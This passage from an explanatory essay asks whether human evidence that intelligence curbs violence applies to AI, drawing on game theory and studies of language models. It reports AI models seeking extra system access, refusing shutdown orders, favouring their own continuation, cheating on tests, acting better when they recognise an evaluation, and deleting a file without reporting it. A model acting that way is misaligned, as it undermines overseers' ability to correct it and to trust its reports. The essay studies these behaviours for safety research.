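In Galloway and Pudney's model, able teenagers steal less because they have better prospects to lose. School is the obvious source of those prospects. Among the boys Lynam and colleagues studied, IQ affected delinquency through school performance for black youths but not for white youths. The reason isn't clear, but perhaps doing badly at school limited the black boys' prospects more, while white boys with poor marks had other ways into a decent job.

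This cause does not change the drive itself. A corporate lawyer may want money as much as a burglar does but has found a safer way to get it.

An AI system has tasks rather than a career to protect, and developers can arrange for honest methods to earn the most reward. A system that cared only about reward would then behave well for as long as that arrangement held. Greater intelligence would make it better at honest work, but also better at finding places where nobody checks, much as clever people find gaps in tax law.

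### Empathy and upbringing

Upbringing is the most promising candidate for weakening a drive, because parents can change what a child wants as well as what the child does about it. Frisell and colleagues have unusually good data on upbringing because they compared half-brothers as well as full brothers. The coefficient linking intelligence to violent convictions was −0.19 across unrelated men, −0.16 between half-brothers raised apart, and −0.13 between half-brothers raised together.

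Half-brothers are equally related whether or not they share a home, so overall relatedness can't explain the difference between −0.16 and −0.13. Random error in the test can't explain it either, since Frisell and colleagues calculated that error would affect the two groups almost equally. The shared home is the most obvious explanation, but something about mothers, including pregnancy, could also be responsible, because nearly all the half-brothers who grew up together had the same mother and most of those who grew up apart had the same father.

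Money alone probably doesn't explain whatever the home contributes. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, found that each extra $15,000 of family income at age 15 was associated with a 23 percent lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. The link disappeared when the researchers compared siblings whose family's income had changed between the years they each turned 15.

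To the extent that the human pattern comes from good homes, it gives no reason to expect the same pattern in smarter machines. Intelligence also does not seem to produce empathy by itself, at least among the Pittsburgh delinquents.

Post-training is the closest thing a language model has to an upbringing. It might produce a model that cares about people, or one that has only learned what caring people write. If it does produce care, that care comes from the training and not from greater capability, so a more capable model without the training would need another source of kindness.

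### Skill at cooperating

Intelligence has a more direct role in sustained cooperation, which economists study with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both betray, each gets 1. If one betrays and the other cooperates, the betrayer gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more points by betraying, whatever the other player does.

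Repeating the game changes this. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the first betrayal and then betrays for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the player puts on the next round compared with this one. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Betraying is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

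δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.75, cooperation is worth 12 points and betrayal 8. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and betrayal about 5.3. Patience therefore favours cooperation. A high chance that the game will continue does too, because it enters the formula in the same way.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether more intelligent people are better at cooperating when they interact repeatedly. University students took a test of non-verbal reasoning and came back two days later to play a game for money. The researchers had divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, without telling them how, and everyone played only within their own group. In each round, two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who betrayed each other got 25 each. A player who betrayed a cooperator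 got 50, and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner.

The two groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the higher-scoring group reached 80 to 90 percent while the lower-scoring group stayed at about 40 percent.

The more intelligent players don't seem to have been any nicer, so this result supports the argument from human experience less than it first appears to. When Proto and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual high-scoring session. In a different game, where breaking a successful agreement brought no immediate gain, intelligence made almost no difference.

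The groups differed mostly in how often they made one kind of mistake. Just after both partners had cooperated, less intelligent players were more likely to take the extra 2 points and ruin an arrangement that was earning them 48 a round. More intelligent players punished betrayal at least as reliably. Proto and colleagues conclude that "intelligence modulates the response to incentives, rather than directly determining behavior".

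Everyone in the experiment was presumably trying to earn points, and the more intelligent players found a better way to earn them. A capable machine could well have the same skill, and it would also be able to tell when cooperation no longer benefited it. (The section "How drive-like behaviour changes as language models become more capable" covers language models in economic games.)

The students didn't know how intelligent their partners were, whereas an advanced AI dealing with a human would. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) had 100 people in Germany play the same prisoner's dilemma in groups of mixed intelligence. Some saw their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Higher scorers who knew they had the higher score were about 12 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating than those who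 didn't know, and the effect grew with the gap in scores. As a result, their partners earned less in the opening rounds. Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers didn't trust the others to understand the game. In a second game, the two players had to settle on one of two outcomes but preferred different ones, and higher scorers who knew their position pushed harder for the outcome they preferred.

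A modest difference in test scores is far smaller than the gap between a human and a superintelligence, but it still reduced cooperation between people who had equal power over each other.

### When one side is too strong to punish

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the players have equal power. If one player is so strong that the other can't punish it and has to keep cooperating, like a conquered village paying tribute, betrayal earns the strong player 5 points in every round, against 3 for cooperation. With patience δ, the totals are 5/(1 − δ) and 3/(1 − δ), so betrayal earns more at every level of patience. The gap grows with patience, from 4 points at δ = 0.5 to 200 points at δ = 0.99.

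In intermediate cases, where the weaker side can limit a betrayer to p points a round, cooperation is worthwhile when δ is at least 2/(5 − p). This threshold is the original 0.5 when p = 1 and rises to 0.67 when p = 2. Once p reaches 3, no player who values the future even slightly less than the present will cooperate.

The peaceful habits of intelligent humans may therefore depend on a rough equality of power. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and Wrangham argues that weaker men have long been able to plan together to kill him. Someone who understands this has a good reason to keep his promises. A machine with the same understanding would not have this reason if nobody could threaten it.

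Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out how much inequality cooperation can survive. In their game, each player gets an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally. With two players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.8 and the partner gets 0.8. Full cooperation can last only if each player would lose more from the partner's future refusals than it saves by refusing now:

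0.8 × δ × (partner's income) ≥ 0.2 × (own income)

The richer player's income can therefore be at most 4δ times the poorer player's. If the richer player has more than four times as much, no amount of patience makes full cooperation stable. Hilbe told Nautilus that the harm from too much inequality was "the most robust result that we have".

Moderate inequality can help cooperation, though. If the richer player's contributions grow by a factor of 1.9 and the poorer one's by 1.3, the condition allows an income ratio of up to 13 to 1, because the richer player loses only 5 percent of what they contribute. When Hauser and colleagues tested two-player versions online, total earnings were highest when the more productive player also had the larger income, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player had it. So a highly productive machine could be much richer than its human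 partners and still have reason to cooperate with them, as long as the gap was not too large.

Real people also rely less on threats than these formulas suggest. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) let strong and weak players punish each other during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who had betrayed their partner were most likely to switch to cooperation if the partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. This suggests that fear isn't the only basis for cooperation. But even the weak players in that experiment could refuse to cooperate, which the conquered village can't do.

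### What might restrain a stronger machine

An AI might cooperate because it cares about the other side. Suppose the strong player counts each of its partner's points as worth w of its own. Cooperation is then worth 3 + 3w points a round to it and betrayal is worth 5, so it will cooperate if w is at least two-thirds, however weak the partner is and however impatient the strong player is. This is the most secure of the possible restraints because it doesn't depend on anybody's ability to retaliate. But it requires quite a lot of care, and more when betrayal is more tempting. If betrayal gave 30 points instead of 5, the strong player would have to value its partner's points at least nine times as much as its own.

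Institutions might also be able to punish a machine that no single person could. If a court detects one betrayal in four, it would have to take away more than 8 points each time, because a penalty of 8 would, on average, only cancel the 2 points gained by each betrayal. Hauser and colleagues caution that richer players may corrupt such institutions or "play the system", and a machine that was better at law and persuasion than any judge would be well equipped to do both.

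Other AI systems could do some of the enforcing, since they might need reliable rules among themselves and prefer that no system break them. Those rules might not protect humans, just as ancient Athens had courts and laws for its citizens but still kept slaves.

Or the machine might gain more from trade than from conquest. An AI that was better than humans at everything could still benefit from leaving some tasks to them and spending its own time on whatever it did best. In the game, this would raise the payoff for mutual cooperation above 3 points, and once it passed 5 the strong player would have no reason to betray anyone. But trade would have to bring in more than the machine could get by taking what people own and using the land and energy for something else. For example, farmers worked with horses for thousands of years, but mostly stopped when they could buy tractors.

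### How far the human data stretch

Even a perfect study of why intelligent people are less violent would have trouble telling us about machines, because the people in it all have nearly the same drives. Let A be aggression, I intelligence and S sympathy, and suppose that

A = a + bI + cS + dIS

where a, b, c and d are fixed numbers. The last term allows intelligence to have a different effect in a sympathetic mind than in an unsympathetic one. If everybody in the sample has S = 1, the equation becomes A = (a + c) + (b + d)I, and the data reveal only the sum b + d. Say that it comes out at −0.1. That fits b = −0.1 and d = 0, in which case intelligence calms any mind. It fits b = 0.3 and d = −0.4 just as well, and then intelligence would make a mind with no sympathy more aggressive. A larger sample of the same kind of people wouldn't help to choose between them.

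Humans vary somewhat in sympathy, so researchers could learn a little about d by comparing ordinary people with psychopaths. But psychopaths still have human bodies and appetites, and can go to prison like anyone else.

The human data also cover a limited range of intelligence, perhaps four or five standard deviations, with few people at the top, where the decline in offending had already levelled off in Finland. There is no reason to believe that a straight line through those points predicts the behaviour of a mind a thousand times more capable. A trend can reverse outside the range in which it was measured. Someone who had measured water only as it cooled from 30°C to 4°C would have seen it shrink and would expect ice to sink, but below 4°C water starts to expand, and ice floats.

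Nearly all the evidence comes from people living under working legal systems. Intelligence may appear to calm people partly because more intelligent people are better at adapting to places where violence is punished. When the Nazi state organised violence, many highly intelligent people helped run it.

Frisell and colleagues had a very large sample of Swedish men, but all of them had the same kind of mind, a human one. We can learn a lot about that population from the study, but little about whether the same pattern would appear in other kinds of mind, such as AI.

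## How drive-like behaviour changes as language models become more capable

Researchers can look for the human pattern outside humans by giving the same test to language models that range from weak to very strong. If intelligence weakens drives in general, stronger models should seek power, survival and rank less than weaker ones. If Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence and drives are unrelated, capability should make no difference. If instrumental convergence is right, stronger models should seek power and survival more.

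The results so far don't fit any one of these predictions. Some drive-like behaviour falls as models become more capable, some rises, and much of it seems to depend on how developers trained the model. ("Drive-like" refers only to what a model does or says it would choose. These tests can't show whether it feels anything.)

### Where a model's dispositions come from

If Marks and colleagues are right, a language model can pick up human dispositions, such as impatience, from its training text even though it never evolved. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to sixty months later. People tend to discount a future sum by a large percentage for the first month of waiting and a much smaller one for, say, the thirty-seventh, rather than by the same percentage every month. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely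 followed this human pattern, and larger models generally fitted it better than smaller ones. GPT-4o has no living expenses and doesn't age, so it most likely picked up this habit from human text.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, even across developers. They suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. Post-training may also contribute. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites an argument that training on human feedback rewards consensus answers.

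Rewards also produce dispositions. An agent that earns reward for passing tests may learn to pass them by any means it can find. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

### What models say about power

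The study by Mazeika and colleagues dates from February 2025, so all 23 of its models are now old. The researchers wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model many pairs of outcomes and asked which it would prefer, and the model had to answer A or B. From these choices they estimated how much utility each outcome had for the model, using this formula for the probability that it picks x over y:

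P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. For example, if x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84 percent of the time. The formula fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models also had fewer contradictory preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

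The researchers then scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and checked whether models preferred those that gave more. They measured capability with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. More capable models opposed coercive power, which requires physical force, more strongly, although a few capable models still favoured it. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of capability. They also moderately favoured outcomes in which systems similar to themselves spread.

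This looks a lot like the human data, where more intelligent people commit less violence but hold more of the top jobs. Defenders of the argument from human experience can fairly cite the result on coercive power. But developers train models to avoid violence, and larger models may just learn this better.

The result on corrigibility is less comforting, because larger models gave lower rankings to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. The researchers tested this by describing a future in which a model's strong preference for x over y had flipped, and looking at how the model ranked that future among all the other outcomes. The result fits Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that capable agents will want to keep their present goals, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

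Some of these trends could come from noise. A small model that answers half at random will show only weak correlations with anything, so larger models' stronger apparent opposition to coercion or to change may come partly from answering more consistently. However, noise should also have hidden part of the smaller models' preference for non-coercive power, and the correlation measuring that preference didn't grow with capability.

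### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

Forcing a model to choose can make a faint preference look like a strong one. In the original study, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. When the researchers removed the midpoint, the ranking of countries returned. They also found that reversing the order of a survey's answer options, or changing their format, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The repeat covered only the value of lives, so the original results on power and corrigibility might hold up better.

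Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first worked out the preferences of seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Then they had each model write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

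In blind comparisons, judges preferred the work models did for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no different from chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced work that the judges preferred 76.8 percent of the time. The models also did somewhat worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

If a person claimed to want something badly but never made any extra effort to get it, we would doubt the claim. These results are a good reason to doubt that a model's ranking of outcomes works like a drive. But the outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. None offered the model power or survival, and it might still work harder for those. Mazeika and colleagues do report that the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time in open questions, such as which painting to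 save from a fire, but those answers are only statements about imaginary cases.

### Selfishness in economic games

In economic games, a model has to give something up to help others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used the same kind of shared-pot game as Hauser and colleagues, with four players and a pot that doubled, so a player got back only half of each point they contributed.

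GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away, but in only about a third when the researchers had it work through 15 steps of reasoning first. They also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers. The table shows how many times out of 100 each contributed.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
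| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning made OpenAI's and Google's models far less generous but hardly changed Claude. The reasoning models weren't more aggressive. In one game, a player could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person unfairly. The reasoning model o1 did so 59 times out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

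In a single round, a player who keeps their points earns more, so o1 may just have been better at the game. But over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. The reverse happened among Proto's students, where the more intelligent groups were better at keeping up a profitable arrangement. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the students knew how likely another round was, while the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain.

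Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models see what had happened in earlier rounds. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, received 20 tokens in each, and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment of the same kind. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, rising from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest.

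Greed probably doesn't explain this behaviour, since a model can't spend the tokens it earns. Developers train reasoning models on problems with correct answers, and a model may treat the game as another such problem, in which the correct answer is whatever earns it the most. A model that treated a real task the same way could behave selfishly without wanting anything for itself. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are dated, but they show that better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model kinder.

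### Survival

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether models object more to being switched off when they reason for longer. In a typical question, they told the model that its developers had built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, then asked whether it was okay with that. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 47 percent of its answers, down from 60 percent. OpenAI o3's share rose from 72 to 76 percent, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71 or 72 percent.

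Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to answer that it had no sense of self-preservation. After long reasoning, its answers sometimes described "a deep reluctance" to stop, but often questioned whether this was real or only simulated. Human text contains many reflections on death, and a model that writes at length about its own end may produce similar ones. Gema and colleagues say they focused on this test because its trends were clear. Most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy results, so longer reasoning doesn't generally make models more inclined to preserve themselves.

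In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tried to detect self-preservation without asking the models about it. They gave 23 models 1,000 made-up decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model faced the same decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model argued for keeping the old system when playing that system and for switching when playing the replacement.

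Most models did this more than 40 percent of the time. When playing the system in use, they invented switching costs and risks that they dismissed when playing the replacement. They did this most often when the new system was only slightly better. Several models did it even when the old system was more likely to write malicious code.

The models also took a difficult science exam, so we can check whether the more capable ones were less biased. The correlation between exam score and self-preservation bias, calculated from the published results, is about −0.2, which is too weak in a sample of 23 models to distinguish from zero. Without the two lowest-scoring models, it becomes slightly positive. In this sample, capability therefore barely predicts the bias. GPT-5.2, for example, scored higher on the exam than GPT-5.1 but showed the bias in 61 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5.1.

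Reasoning seemed to reduce the bias, unlike higher exam scores. One small OpenAI model's bias fell from 70 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 38 percent at its highest. The ordinary form of Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed the bias in 77 percent of cases, and the reasoning form showed it in 33 percent.

A model might have done better because it realised what was being tested. When the researchers added the words "This is an evaluation", the bias of the reasoning version of Qwen3 fell from 33 to 20 percent, while that of the ordinary version hardly changed. The drop may be chance, since the reasoning version's results varied by about 15 points between runs. But the researchers also saw models sometimes recognise a self-preservation test while reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could behave worse in real use.

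The test also has trouble separating self-preservation from role-playing. A model may argue for whichever system it is assigned to play without having any stake in the outcome, as a lawyer does for a client. The researchers compared the answers with those of a model playing a neutral judge, which mostly agreed with the replacement's answers and conflicted with those of the system in use. This shows that the role distorted the answers, but a model that was only playing its role well would produce the same result.

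Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the lowest bias, at 3.5 percent, but it may have been too willing to be replaced. When the researchers used real systems and their published scores, it agreed to let nearly any other model replace it, including a version of GPT-5 that scored lower. This is reassuring if the worry is that a model will refuse to be replaced, but Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training taught it to give way without weighing the evidence.

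### Rank

Human writing is full of hierarchies, so language models could plausibly have learned to respond to rank. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rate how positive a film review was. Each copy was then shown the other's rating and could change its own. When the prompt called one copy a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent for the senior moving towards the junior's.

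Titles had much less effect when one model was more capable than the other. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, gave way to GPT-4.1-nano about three-quarters of the time, whether the prompt made GPT-3.5 the senior or the junior. When Barkett made GPT-3.5 the senior, GPT-4.1-nano gave way equally often. Among people, rank can influence a decision even when the rank has nothing to do with ability.

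In an early trial, listing a model's qualifications had almost no effect. The large difference appeared only after the prompt included an explicit statement of whose judgement should count for more, so the junior copy was probably just following instructions. Neither copy had a chance to seek a higher position or defend the one it had. The experiment shows that models defer to assigned rank, not that they want to dominate. It also provides little evidence about the effect of capability, because it used only two small models from one company.

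### Power-seeking without a prompt

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested what models do when they have real work and a chance to take more control than they need, which questionnaires and role-play don't show. It made seven models administrators of a Linux computer and gave them tasks such as setting up a secure login or creating a new user account. The models could also quietly give themselves extra access. An AI judge flagged any actions that went beyond the task, and people then checked the flagged cases.

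People confirmed 40 cases of power-seeking in 2,800 tasks (1.4 percent). The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate may be too high, because the model often started the next task before anyone told it to, and the researchers think much of this was confusion. When they explicitly told Gemini to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates are not simply the result of the judge missing cases.

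In half of the runs, the prompt warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. The warning didn't clearly increase power-seeking, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to it. The model went back to tasks it had failed to try to raise its score, and said openly that it was doing so. This is a mild form of survival as an instrumental goal, pursued by doing the assigned work better.

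The rates depended more on how long a task took. Models that needed 16 to 20 turns sought power in 8.7 percent of tasks, and models that finished within five turns did so in 1 percent. The whole test was ten short tasks in a row. An agent that works for weeks has far more chances to gather access it doesn't need, and even a 1 percent rate could matter a great deal across millions of tasks.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows that such behaviour also occurs outside purpose-built tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived people about it. We can't infer from a collection like this how common the behaviour is, and going beyond a task doesn't always mean seeking power.

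### Orders to stop

The models in *SysAdmin* were much worse at obeying an order to stop. At the start, the researchers gave each model a code, ALPHA-7, that would identify a genuine security alert. Later they sent an alert with this code and told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 percent of these orders and GPT-5.2 about 40 percent.

The models' explanations had little to do with survival. Claude argued that someone must have stolen the code, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user's message. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, which the system had no way to send. Grok 4 treated the alert as an attempt to trick it into ignoring its safety instructions. Developers train models to resist such tricks, so the refusals may be a side effect of training that is useful elsewhere. (Conflicting instructions can also produce apparent resistance. Migliarini and colleagues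 mention a 2025 report of agents resisting shutdown, which critics thought might have this explanation.)

OpenAI, Google and xAI each had two models in the test, and each company's more capable model scored higher for resisting shutdown, though Google's two were close. Six models are only a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. Suspecting that a message is fake takes some sophistication, and a more capable system may find more reasons to doubt a genuine order. Corrigibility could then weaken as capability grows even if the system has no wish to survive, and the motive makes little difference to someone trying to stop it.

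### Capability or training

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Cheating is a good test of whether smarter agents respect limits that get in their way, though it isn't a drive. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent told to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

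OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. But Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 percent, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and several models that anyone can download were among those that cheated most often.

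This comparison can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of training. OpenAI and Anthropic also make the strongest models, which appears to support the argument from human experience, but the companies train their models differently too. Frisell and colleagues had the same difficulty separating intelligence from upbringing. They could compare brothers, whereas no equivalent comparison is available for these models.

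In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all its capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives similar rates for three successive OpenAI models: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to capability and that the researchers attribute it to training. However, these models were all among the strongest of their time, and a link might appear over a wider range of capability.

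Capability makes some kinds of cheating possible. In *SysAdmin*, GPT-5-mini read the tests for a program it couldn't build, then wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. Grok 4 Fast hardly ever cheated, but it gave up on hard tasks after a few turns and never opened the test files. Azarm and colleagues conclude that a model needs ability, pressure to succeed and persistence before it cheats. If training stayed the same, greater capability might therefore lead to more cheating.

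A newer model isn't always better behaved. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Since behaviour can get worse and then better within a few months, it probably depends heavily on training.

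Experiments also suggest that training can change how a model behaves without making it more intelligent. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), found that good behaviour can carry over to other situations too. After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

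Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. This raised the models' test scores but did not improve their results in separate audits. A developer could therefore train a model to score well on tests of power-seeking or self-preservation without changing how it behaves elsewhere.
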